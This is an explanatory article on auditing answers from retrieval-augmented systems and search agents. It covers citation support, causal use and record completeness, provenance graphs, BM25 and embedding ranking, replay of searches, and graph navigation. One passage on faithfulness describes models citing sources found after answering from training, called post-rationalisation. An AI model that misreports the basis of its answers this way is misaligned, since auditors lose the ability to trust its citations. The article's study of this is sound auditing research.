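# Provenance and auditability of question answering by retrieval systems and AI agents

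## What an audit of an answer asks, and what systems record

A question-answering system takes questions and returns answers in ordinary language. Many such systems combine a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, with a way to look things up, such as a search engine, a document store or a database of facts. These systems leave records, such as the queries they sent, the texts they retrieved and the citations they attached. The provenance of an answer consists of the recorded relations that tie it to its sources and to the steps in between. An audit is an attempt, usually made afterwards by someone else, to work out from these records whether the answer is right and why the system gave it. A record that serves one of these aims well may be of little help with the other.

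Answering the question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" takes at least three steps. The system has to find the winners, find the people who directed them, and keep the directors who are American.

An auditor would want to know where the list of winners came from and how recent it is, since the Academy adds a name every year. A sample passage in *ComQA* (2021), a paper on question answering, would be enough to support Tom Hanks's entry, since it gives his wins for *Philadelphia* and *Forrest Gump*. But the passage also contains an error. It calls Hanks "only the fourth actor" to win in consecutive years, then lists four people who did so before him. A system could repeat that sentence exactly and cite it correctly, and its answer would still be wrong.

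The passage doesn't include directors, so the system needs another lookup to find Jonathan Demme (*Philadelphia*) and Robert Zemeckis (*Forrest Gump*). It then needs everyone else who has directed Hanks, because the question is about having worked with a winner, not about the winning film. The auditor's main worry here is omission. If Zemeckis is missing from the answer, the auditor needs to know whether the system never fetched a page about him or fetched one and ignored it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish these two failures.

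Nationality is probably harder to check than it looks. Sam Mendes directed Kevin Spacey's winning performance in *American Beauty*, but Mendes is British (a quiz item on a University of Washington page identifies him that way), so he should not be on the list. Christopher Nolan, who directed Cillian Murphy in *Oppenheimer*, holds both British and American citizenship, and whether he belongs on the list depends on a rule that the question doesn't supply. The auditor would want to know which rule the system applied, and whether it looked the nationality up or guessed it from a related fact. *EAGR* (2026), which describes a method for retrieving facts from a graph, contains a prompt that guards against this kind of guess. The prompt has a language model list every fact the question requires and leave a blank where it has no value yet. In one worked example, the evidence so far is that a certain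 director made a French film, and the correct output leaves her nationality blank and marks the evidence as insufficient. If the system kept a list like that for the Oscar question, an auditor could see which directors it had checked.

### Where the answer can come from

A language model can attempt the Oscar question without looking anything up, using only its parametric knowledge. This is the knowledge it gained in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's article *Academy Award for Best Director winners* this way, with no retrieval, and a notice at the top warns of possible errors. An auditor of such a text has no source to open and must check each name independently.

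In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model writes its answer from texts or facts fetched for the question. In the simplest arrangement, the designer fixes the order of the steps in advance, with one retrieval and then one answer. This works well for simple questions but badly for the Oscar question, because the system can't search for Hanks's directors until it knows that Hanks is a winner.

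A search agent is a language model that decides what to look up next, reads the result and continues until it answers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. Tang and colleagues call a system an agent if the model decides the course of the search, so a loop programmed by a designer does not qualify. An auditor can read the steps of a fixed pipeline from its design, but can find an agent's steps only in its trace, the record of everything that happened in one run.

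Neither arrangement switches off the model's parametric knowledge. A model given ten passages about Tom Hanks may answer from them or from what it learnt about him in training.

### Things retrieved and ways of ranking them

Passage retrieval, graph navigation and embedding search are not quite alternatives, though people often present them as three rival methods. Passages and graph facts are kinds of item that a system retrieves. A passage is a short stretch of a document that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Each such fact is called a triple, for instance (*Philadelphia*, directed by, Jonathan Demme).

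Embedding search ranks stored items by how close their embeddings are to the question's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, made so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The items are often passages, but a system can instead rank passages by matching words, and it can apply embeddings to the nodes of a graph. *TigerVector* (2025) describes a graph database that uses embeddings on nodes. One of its sample queries follows named relations from Alice to the people she knows and to the comments each of them wrote, then ranks pairs of comments by the distance between their embeddings. An auditor can read each relation in that path, but the ranking is based only on the distance between two lists of numbers. It is therefore worth asking both what a system retrieved and how it chose those items, since a label such as "graph-based"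 describes only one of these.

### What the records contain

Research systems tend to keep the fullest traces, perhaps because their builders need them for training. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a search agent whose reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and final answer each appear between their own tags in one continuous text. *Enhancing Agentic Textual Graph Retrieval with Synthetic Stepwise Supervision* (2025) prints the log of an agent that searches a film graph for the genres of films by the director of *The Life of Oharu*. The agent first retrieves triples for the film's director, writer, year and language. It then chooses a relation and keeps only the triple with Kenji Mizoguchi as director. A reader can see which triples the agent had at that point and which it discarded.

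Commercial interfaces return less, and they differ in what they leave out. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* distinguishes three logged actions: searching, opening a page and searching within a page. The entry for a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. According to OpenAI, each citation comes with the source's address and title and the start and end positions in the answer where the source was "used". Google returns the search queries, a list of sources, and links from passages in the answer to items on that list. In its example about the 2024 European football championship, one passage has one source and the next has two. With xAI, a developer can turn inline citations off, and the record may then still list the sources that the system encountered during its search, without indicating where in the answer they belong. For the Oscar question, such a list might show that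 the system came across a biography of Demme, but it would not show which claim, if any, rests on the biography.

OpenAI's word "used" may be too strong. A citation with exact positions shows that the system attached a source to particular words, but not that the source supports those words or that the system would have written something else without it.

### Support, use and completeness

A source supports a claim when its content justifies the claim, whether or not the system used that source. A common test is whether one can truthfully put "According to this source" in front of the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, generalise this test as corroborative attribution. They note that it doesn't depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. A supported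 claim can still be false, as the miscounted Oscar winners show. Support is also a matter of degree, so people judging it need to agree beforehand on how much justification is enough.

A system uses a source, in the causal sense, if its answer would have differed without that source. Worledge and colleagues define a similar relation for training data, which they call contributive attribution, by comparing a model with one trained without the source. The comparison takes less computation for a retrieved passage, because one can remove the passage and run the system again, which is called ablation. Either comparison requires deciding what counts as a different answer. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model asked for the moon's diameter answers "3,475 kilometers". If the model without the source answers "3,475,000 meters", the source made no contribution on a test that compares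 meanings. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute. The definition also works less well when sources duplicate each other. If two pages both give Demme as the director of *Philadelphia*, removing either one may not change the answer, although removing both would.

Completeness means that the record omits nothing on which the answer depended. It differs from the completeness of the answer itself and from what Worledge and colleagues call coverage, which requires a valid source for every claim. An answer to the Oscar question could list forty directors with a sound citation for each, and so have perfect coverage, while its record omitted a failed search that left another twenty directors off the list.

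Each of the three properties can hold without the others.

- **Support alone.** A model answers that Jonathan Demme directed Tom Hanks in *Philadelphia* and cites a film encyclopedia that confirms it. The model knew this from training and would have given the same answer without the page. The page supports the claim, but the answer did not depend on it, and the record has no entry for the parametric knowledge on which the answer did depend.
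- **Use alone.** An agent reads a review that praises *American Beauty* as a great American film, and on the strength of it puts Sam Mendes on the list. Without the review it would have left him out. The review does not support the claim that Mendes is American. The log, moreover, keeps only cited pages, and so lacks the uncited search result from which the agent learnt that Spacey had won.
- **Completeness alone.** A program runs a fixed query against a film database and prints the names that come back. Its log keeps the program, the query, the version of the database and every row. Beneath each answer the program also prints a link to the Academy's home page. The record omits nothing, yet the linked page neither supports the list nor played any part in producing it.

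The example of a complete record has no language model in it because a trace can include every passage a model read and still omit what the model learned in training. By a strict standard, the trace of a language model's answer is therefore probably never complete, and the practical question is how much of what the answer depends on is recorded.

Transparency here means the degree to which a record lets a human reader see what happened in a run. The record must be both complete and legible, since a log of embeddings could omit nothing and still be useless to a person. Verifiability means how easily a reader can get from a claim to a source and determine whether the source justifies the claim. A link to the right sentence makes a claim more verifiable than a link to a long book, even if the book also contains the fact.

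A citation, a path or written reasoning is a faithful record when it reports what the answer depended on. For citations, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the cited document to be among those retrieved, to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and has retrieved one document that states the fact and another that praises Berlin's night-life. Citing the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from there. A model that already had the answer and then looked for a matching document would have produced the same output. The paper calls finding a citation afterwards in this way post-rationalisation, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*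 (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports it in search agents as well.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. To check whether Demme directed Hanks, an auditor only needs to read the source. But a supporting source is little help in working out why the list includes Mendes, or whether the system will make the same kind of mistake again, because it would support the answer equally well if the system had never retrieved it.

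### The run and its support view

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this difference into a data structure in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They represent a single run of an agent as a typed graph, which they call the run's execution provenance. Unlike a knowledge graph, which exists before the question is asked, this graph is produced by the run. Some of its nodes are evidence units (the question, a passage, a tool's output, an intermediate claim, the answer), whose content can be compared with other content. Most of the others are execution units, events with an actor and a time span, such as a retrieval call or a reasoning step.

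Nine types of edge join the nodes. Support, Contradict and Invalidate depend on what the contents are. Derive means that one content was made by transforming another, such as a summary of a passage. Trigger and Depend-on are causal and correspond to use in the causal sense defined above. Trigger concerns whether a step happened, and Depend-on concerns its result. Use, Generate and Update are for record-keeping. The survey's Use is much weaker than the causal sense, since it records only that the software handed something to a step. If a search returns ten passages and all ten go to the model, the graph has ten Use edges, even if the answer depended on only one passage or none.

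Of these edges, the software around the model can log Use and Generate as they occur. Establishing Depend-on requires replay, ablation or information-flow tracking, and Wang and colleagues stress that no refinement of the log will produce it. Establishing Support requires a person or another model to read both contents and judge whether one supports the other. Citations the agent writes and dependences taken from its written reasoning are only declared edges, which the survey ranks as the weakest. Even the logged edges are only as trustworthy as whoever holds the log, because the surveyed systems report no protection against later changes to it.

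Evidence tracing is a view of this graph produced by a fixed rule. The rule keeps the edges for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation, and drops the causal and bookkeeping ones. It adds a "candidate" edge, which marks only a possible contribution, where content could have passed from a source to a claim through the dropped steps and the graph does not yet record whether the source supports the claim. The survey's example is an agent that answers partly from a stored memory which later evidence contradicts. The rule keeps seven of the graph's twenty edges and adds four candidates. An auditor can see from the resulting view that a discredited memory may have reached the answer, but not that a claim resting on that memory set off a tool call.

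Knowing what influenced an answer does not tell an auditor what justifies it. Suppose a search tool returns an error after an agent has found twelve directors, and the agent gives up and answers with those twelve. The error shortened the list but justifies no name on it. Wang and colleagues discuss cases of this form, for which the correct annotation is often a Use edge and a Depend-on edge with no Support edge. The evidence view keeps only a candidate edge from the error message to the answer, the same as for any passage that the model read and nobody has yet judged. One can compute the evidence view from the full graph if the graph already contains the support judgements, but those judgements can't be derived from the logged steps and their causal dependencies.

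An auditor can't reconstruct a run from its support view, because different runs can share the same view. For example, one agent might start from the Best Actor winners and work through their films, while another starts from the American directors it knows from training and looks for a winner in their casts. Both might arrive at the same names with the same supporting passages, and an auditor who checks the claims one at a time could not tell the runs apart. But the second agent could not have found a director it hadn't thought of, so its list is more likely to have gaps, and the order of its searches is the evidence for that.

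## Finding passages by word matching and by embedding search

Every search in a run returns a ranked list, and a system can miss a director because of the ranking even if it searches in a sensible order. Suppose a document store holds a biography of Jonathan Demme with the sentence "Demme, an American filmmaker, made *Philadelphia* with Tom Hanks". If Demme is missing from the answer to the Oscar question, an auditor has to find out which step kept that sentence out of the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it answers. The system may have lost the sentence when it split the document, indexed it, scored it, re-ranked the results or cut the list short. Each of these steps leaves a different record or no record at all.

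### From document to prompt

A system first splits each document into passages, since a whole biography covers too many subjects to rank well for any one of them. The placement of the splits affects what a search finds. If one passage ends with Demme's birth in Baldwin, New York, and the next begins "He later directed Hanks in *Philadelphia*", the second passage doesn't contain Demme's name, and a search for Demme may well miss it. A log can include the document's version and the positions where the passage starts and ends. A hash can identify the version with little computation. It is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone edits a single character. Without the version, an auditor may open the page and read text the model was never given. The auditor also needs the positions to tell whether the model was given the name along with the "he". A passage number is a poor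 substitute for the positions because it points to different text once someone re-splits the store.

The system then builds an index. For word matching, this is an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word and how often the word appears in each. For embedding search, it is a collection of embeddings (or vectors), usually one per passage. The log should identify the index build and its date, the rules for splitting text into words, and the embedding model and its version. The date matters because a biography added on Tuesday can't have influenced an answer given on Monday.

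The query that reaches the index often differs from what the user typed. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a test of language models on exam questions for nuclear reactor operators, the query is the question together with all four answer options, so the words of the three wrong answers also affect which passages are retrieved. The biomedical system described in *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses two queries for one answer. It searches PubMed, a collection of about 30 million documents, with the question alone and keeps 1,000 candidates. It then re-ranks these against a "narrative", a description of what the user wants to know and leave out. A log with a single query field could not record both steps correctly.

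Re-ranking usually relies on a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one passage together and returns a score. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the system applies it only to the candidates from the faster search. The cross-encoder that Sahoo and colleagues use accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and text beyond that limit can't affect the score. If a log keeps both the original and the revised rank, an auditor can see whether the search ranked the Demme passage 800th or ranked it 12th and the re-ranker then moved it down. A better query might help in the first case, and a better re-ranker in the second.

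Finally, the system keeps the top *k* passages and discards the rest. Sahoo and colleagues keep ten and discard 990. Logs usually omit the discarded candidates, although they are the best evidence of why a passage was left out. The search tool in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) keeps them with little overhead. It requests up to 1,000 results, displays five, and lets the agent page further down the same list without searching again. It returns an identifier for the search, the identifiers of all the documents in the stored ranking, and those of the documents it displayed. If the Demme biography is at rank 40, an auditor knows that the agent could have paged down to it but didn't. If it isn't in the list, the agent couldn't have reached it with that query.

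Even a selected passage may reach the language model incomplete, because the software may cut off the end of the last passage if the prompt runs out of room. Only the exact prompt shows this truncation, so a list of retrieved passages isn't enough to detect it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats packing, the assembly of the prompt from the retrieved texts, as a separate stage, so that its failures aren't mistaken for failures of retrieval or of the language model.

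### BM25 and its named words

The most common formula for word matching is BM25. It gives a passage *p* a score for a query *Q* by adding up one term for each query word *t*:

score(*Q*, *p*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *p*) × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f*(*t*, *p*) + *K*(*p*))

*K*(*p*) = *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × length of *p* / average passage length)

Here *f*(*t*, *p*) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages in the store and *n* is the number that contain the word. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly further repetitions of the word stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much the score is lowered for long passages.

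This example searches a store of 10,000 passages with the Oscar question, using *k*₁ = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75 and dropping function words such as "which" and "the". One passage, of average length, mentions that Hanks "won the Best Actor Oscar for *Philadelphia*, directed by Jonathan Demme, and won again for *Forrest Gump*". With invented but plausible counts, its score is as follows.

| Word in the question | Passages containing it | Times in this passage | Contribution |
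|---|---|---|---|
| oscar | 200 | 1 | 3.9 |
| actor | 500 | 1 | 3.0 |
| won | 1,500 | 2 | 2.7 |
| best | 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 |
| american | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| directors, worked, actors | any number | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **11.9** |

The second "won" raises that word's contribution by only 43%, and ten mentions would count about 2.2 times as much as one. "Directed" adds nothing because it isn't the same string as "directors". Many systems reduce words to their stems to avoid this, which is one reason to log the rules. The sentence about Demme the American filmmaker matches the question only on "american". If its passage is also of average length, it scores 1.6 and is probably left out of the prompt. An auditor can see from these numbers that the search found evidence about winners and almost none about nationality. A separate search for Demme's nationality would have been the obvious fix.

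The exam study uses BM25 rather than embeddings because lexical retrieval is "fully reproducible from the corpus alone", with no embedding model whose version might change. An auditor also needs the constants and the exact formula to reproduce the results. Sahoo and colleagues use *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, whereas the values in the table above come from *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Efficient Cloud Knowledge Base Search* (2026), which describes a system for telecom operators. The IDF formula in the telecom paper ends with "+ 1", which can be read as inside or outside the logarithm. The weight of "oscar" is 3.9 if the 1 is inside and 4.9 if it is outside. The paper's remark that no word can have a negative weight is true only if the 1 is inside.

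*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that, before searching, an agent with an inverted index can also look up whether a word occurs in the collection, how many documents contain it, and how much it could add to a score. An auditor with an archived copy of the index can look up the same information afterwards.

BM25 dates from the 1990s, but builders of search agents still use it for good reasons. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared agents on 150 questions. An agent that searched the full collection with BM25 scored 69.4, about 32 points more than an agent that worked through the raw files. In a small replay test from the same study, the agent had to use the original question as its first search, and the top five results matched those of plain BM25, in the same order, every time.

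Word matching fails when a query and a passage use different words for the same thing. For example, a passage that mentions an "Academy Award" gets no score for the query word "oscar". Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured this effect on a small collection of statements about what people like. When they replaced the liked items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25 lost more than 89% of its score, while a strong embedding model lost 38.9%.

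### Cosine similarity and its nameless dimensions

Embedding search avoids that problem by comparing vectors instead of words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors dimension by dimension, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

For example, a query might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and two passages might have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

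- For (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.
- For (0, 1), it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0 + 0.80 = 0.80.

The system ranks (0.8, 0.6) higher. Like a BM25 score, the score of 0.96 is a sum that anyone with the vectors can recompute. But its terms come from dimensions 1 and 2, and nobody chose a meaning for either dimension. With real embeddings, the sum has hundreds or thousands of such terms.

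There is little reason to expect that interpreting each dimension would explain the ranking, because a score's breakdown by dimension depends partly on the choice of axes, and the ranking doesn't. For example, rotating all three vectors by the same angle can turn the query into (1, 0) and the passages into (0.96, −0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). The similarities and ranking stay the same, but the score of 0.96 now comes entirely from dimension 1, where before it came equally from both dimensions. Training may happen to give some axes a meaning, but the score isn't evidence that it has.

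For the Oscar question, a log of embeddings and scores might show that a passage about Demme scored 0.80, below the cutoff of 0.83. It would not show whether the passage scored too low because it doesn't mention the Oscars, because it is mostly about his early life, or because of a quirk in the model's training.

### Similar topic, opposite claim

A high similarity score means that the embedding model treats two texts as similar, which depends heavily on their topic. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching with a claim such as "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will retrieve papers about X and Y whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else, because the shared names dominate the similarity. For the Oscar question, "Sam Mendes is an American director" and "Sam Mendes is a British director" differ only in nationality, so a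 search for evidence that he is American is likely to rank the sentence that refutes it near the top.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested this on 63,372 pairs of near-identical documents. Each pair started with a document that supports a known claim. A language model wrote a contradicting claim, then rewrote only the supporting part of the document so that it supported the new claim. In one pair, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became one saying that it "often remains elevated". The researchers then compared the scores of the two versions for the same query.

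Where the edit changed less than 2% of the document, BM25 scored the original higher than the edited version in 84% of pairs. The two embedding models did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With larger edits, BM25's figure fell to about 61%, and the embedding models stayed between 49% and 61%. The edits were meant to stop the document from supporting the original claim, but they did not always do so. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs, and one judged that the edit had succeeded in only 58% of them, while the other put it at 88%.

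BM25 can rank a passage above an edited version that contradicts it, but it does not recognise the contradiction. If the edit removes a query word, the score falls by that word's contribution. If the edit adds a "not", the document gets slightly longer and every contribution shrinks a little. Both effects favour the original, whether or not it is true. For a query about American directors, BM25 would rank "Mendes is American" slightly above "Mendes is not American". An auditor can trace the difference in score to particular words.

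Sahoo and colleagues ran into a related problem when they searched for papers that contradict a given medical claim. On a test set with known answers, their elaborate embedding-based searches had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023. This measure averages one divided by the rank of the first correct result, so a system would score 0.023 if the first contradicting paper always ranked about 43rd. A design built on BM25 reached 0.750 for contradictions. The improvement isn't all due to BM25, because the design also filters the top 1,000 results for sentences with one of 23 patterns of negation, such as "no evidence of", and passes these to a model that classifies contradictions. The filter misses contradictions that contain no negation. For example, it would discard "Mendes is a British director", which contradicts the claim that he is American.

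Neither a word-matching score nor an embedding score can replace a judgement of whether a cited passage supports the system's claim.

### What it takes to replay a search

Replaying a search means running the old query again and checking whether it returns the same passages. Comparing a query with every vector in a store of millions takes too long, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which looks at only some of them. One method links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Another sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest few. Both involve random choices when the index is built, so people often blame them when a replay fails.

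Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, did not find this problem. They built each kind of index five times from the same stored embeddings and ran the same queries, and every run returned the same documents in the same order. The result held on ordinary processors, graphics processors and a cluster of four machines. But they fixed the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Their experiment therefore shows that approximate search is repeatable for someone who has the seed or the index itself, but not that indexes built with different seeds would return the same results. A repeatable search can also be wrong, because if it misses the Demme passage, a replay will miss it again. An auditor who suspects this can run an exact search over the same vectors and look for passages that only the exact search returns.

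Changing the embedding model changes the results far more. Wang and Tallent compared three widely used models on 5,000 documents, using exact search so that only the model differed. Any two models shared on average only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they ranked the shared documents quite differently. An auditor who replays an old question on a newer model is thus more or less testing a different system. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can embed the old query again, so the search can be repeated only if someone logged the query's vector and kept the old index. Changing the vectors' numerical precision matters much less. Rounding them from 32 bits to various shorter formats moved them by between 0.0004 and 0.006. Wang and Tallent didn't report whether this altered any ranking, though it could presumably swap two passages with nearly equal scores.

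Adding documents also changes the results. Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and ran the queries again. On average, 80% of each query's original top 50 remained, with a range from 64% to 92% for one of the index types. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged store, so they would displace roughly 20% of the original results if they were as relevant as the old ones. The remaining documents kept their order exactly, because the similarity of a query and a passage depends only on their two vectors.

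BM25 scores lack this stability because their word weights depend on the whole collection, so new documents can change the order of old ones. If someone adds 5,000 passages that all mention the Oscars to the store of 10,000 above, and the average length stays the same, the contribution of "oscar" to the Hanks passage's score falls from 3.9 to 1.1. "Best" and "won" gain a little if none of the new passages contains them, and a passage about some other prize could overtake the one about Hanks. A cosine score depends on only two vectors, but it is opaque, whereas an auditor can see how much each word adds to a BM25 score. To reproduce either ranking in full, the auditor needs the store as it was at the time of the search.

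When a system combines several searches, a passage's final score can also depend on the other candidates in each list. The telecom system takes 40 candidates from embedding search, 40 from BM25 and 15 from a knowledge graph. It rescales the scores within each list so that the best candidate gets about 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds them up with weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. If the cosine scores in a list run from 0.80 to 0.96, a passage at 0.90 gets 0.625. The same passage would get 0 if it were the worst in its list, and the system also assigns 0 to a passage that the search never found. Someone who has only the final score can't tell whether a search ranked the passage last or missed it, and can't recompute the score without the full candidate lists. A common alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, merges the lists by position and, as *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes, needs no calibration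 of scores. Logging the ranks is then enough to recompute the result, but the ranks don't show whether a passage scored slightly or far above the next one.

### Attempts to make embedding scores readable

Several lines of research try to keep the flexibility of embeddings and get back something like BM25's list of words. In late interaction, the method of the ColBERT model, every token of the query and the passage has its own vector. For each query token, the system finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up these best similarities:

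score(*Q*, *p*) = Σ over query tokens *i* of the maximum over passage tokens *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ)

A log can record each match. It might show that "oscar" matched "Academy" most closely, with a similarity of 0.8, a match that BM25 would have missed. However, each vector also depends on the words around its token, so the vector for "Academy" in a sentence about Hanks differs from the one in a sentence about a military academy. The log therefore shows where in the passage the score came from, but only partly explains why. The index must also store a vector for every token in every passage.

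Learned sparse models such as SPLADE represent a text by weights on the words of a fixed vocabulary, with most weights set to zero. The score is again a sum over named words. An auditor can quickly read the list of weighted words, but it may include words that aren't in the passage. For example, a passage that mentions only an "Academy Award" can receive a weight for "oscar". A trained neural network assigns these weights, and reading the passage doesn't reveal why "oscar" got 1.4 and not 0.3.

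One can also attribute the similarity score to individual words without changing the embedding model. The simplest way is word-level ablation, which means deleting a word from the query, embedding the query again and measuring how far the similarity falls. If deleting "American" lowers it from 0.80 to 0.74, then "American" accounts for 0.06 by this measure. These differences don't generally add up to the whole score, because the model computes the embedding from all the words together. If "Oscar" and "Best Actor" carry much the same information, deleting either one may change the score very little, just as removing one of two duplicate sources may leave an answer unchanged.

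Since 2024, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each text's vector using a few features from a large set, then reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can name. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained such networks on the embeddings of over 420,000 abstracts from computer science and astronomy, and found families of related features at different levels of generality. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) observes that most work of this kind interpreted the embeddings themselves and did less to explain why a search returned a particular document.

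Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, come closer to what an auditor needs. They trained the autoencoder so that its features would still work for retrieval, and report nearly the same accuracy as with the original vectors. They could also change the ranking by turning features up or down, for instance to favour documents with a certain perspective. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the system returns. But two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can still return different results for the particular question an auditor is examining. Unless the live system ranks by the features themselves, the explanation describes a close copy of it. An auditor should at least check that the copy returns the same passages for that question before relying on the explanation.

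### What a single vector can't represent

A search can miss passages for reasons that can't be seen in any score. Weller and colleagues prove a limit on what embedding search can return when each text has a single vector. Suppose a system returns the top *k* of *n* passages, and every possible set of *k* passages should be the result of some query. Each set then needs a query vector that scores all its members above every other passage by a gap of at least 2γ. Query vectors for different sets must therefore lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere in *d* dimensions, so the number of possible sets can't exceed (1 + 1/γ) to the power *d*.

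For γ = 0.1 and a million passages, embeddings need at least 425 dimensions to be able to return any possible set of 100 passages, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Embeddings for web search typically have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The requirement is extreme because no user needs every possible set, but questions that combine conditions, such as being American and having directed a winner, do require sets of documents that otherwise have little in common.

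To see whether this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues built a benchmark called LIMIT. It consists of 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with exactly two correct descriptions. The correct descriptions come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair within it. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. BM25 was close to perfect, and a ColBERT-style model did far better than the single-vector models without solving the task. (The synonym test described earlier used the 46 descriptions alone.)

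There is some reason to doubt that the failure comes from the number of dimensions. In the same paper, vectors that the researchers adjusted directly, without a language model, could represent all the pairs among 46 documents in 12 dimensions, while the failing models have up to 4,096. According to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), five dimensions are enough for every pair if the gap in scores can be arbitrarily small. The limit depends a good deal on how wide a gap is required.

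Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute the difficulty instead to the query encoder, the model that turns a question into a vector. They found that the right query vector usually exists but the trained encoder doesn't produce it. Keeping the stored document vectors fixed, they computed, for each query, a vector that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, while trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, although it had seen all of those documents in training. A ColBERT-style model trained on the same data found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a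 small network could solve perfectly, but on which a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

The geometric limits still matter. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that some rankings need exponentially larger representations with one vector per text than with several. On a benchmark modelled on these cases, single-vector models did badly and improved only marginally with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) also warns of "hidden" documents that can't be the top result for any query. This can happen when the system ranks by dot product. Cosine similarity prevents it, except for duplicates, because a query vector equal to the document's own would put that document first.

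On present evidence, the query encoder seems the more likely cause in most ordinary cases, and an auditor could check a particular case with the calculation that Wikum and colleagues use. The auditor picks out the passages that the system should have returned, including the one about Demme, and looks for a query vector that ranks them all above the rest of the archived index. If the auditor finds one, the index could have returned those passages, and the fault lies in how the system turned the question into a vector. If an exhaustive search finds no such vector, rewording the question won't return all the passages in one search, and the system would have needed several searches or a different kind of index. The check requires knowing which passages were the right ones, and an auditor investigating an omission often doesn't know that yet.

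## Graph navigation and the path it records

A knowledge graph lets a system deal with the conditions of a question one at a time, by following named relations from one entity to the next. Anyone who sees the path Best Actor Oscar → Colin Firth → Tom Hooper can tell why Hooper is a candidate for the Oscar question. The path doesn't show whether the system considered the other winners, or how it concluded that Hooper is American. (He is British.)

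### From the question to a path

In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a language model navigates the graph by repeating a few steps. For the Oscar question, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The model picks out the entities that the question mentions, such as the Best Actor Oscar, and the software matches them to nodes in the graph.
2. The database lists every relation attached to those nodes, in either direction.
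3. The model scores the relations and keeps the most promising, such as the one that leads to the winners.
4. The database returns the entities at the other end, and the model again keeps only a few.
5. The model judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it goes back to step 2 and starts from the entities it kept.

The database lookups are exact and repeatable, but the model makes all the choices. Sun and colleagues followed three paths at a time for at most three hops, and with those settings one question can take up to 22 calls to the model. The final path records the options the model chose but not those it rejected.

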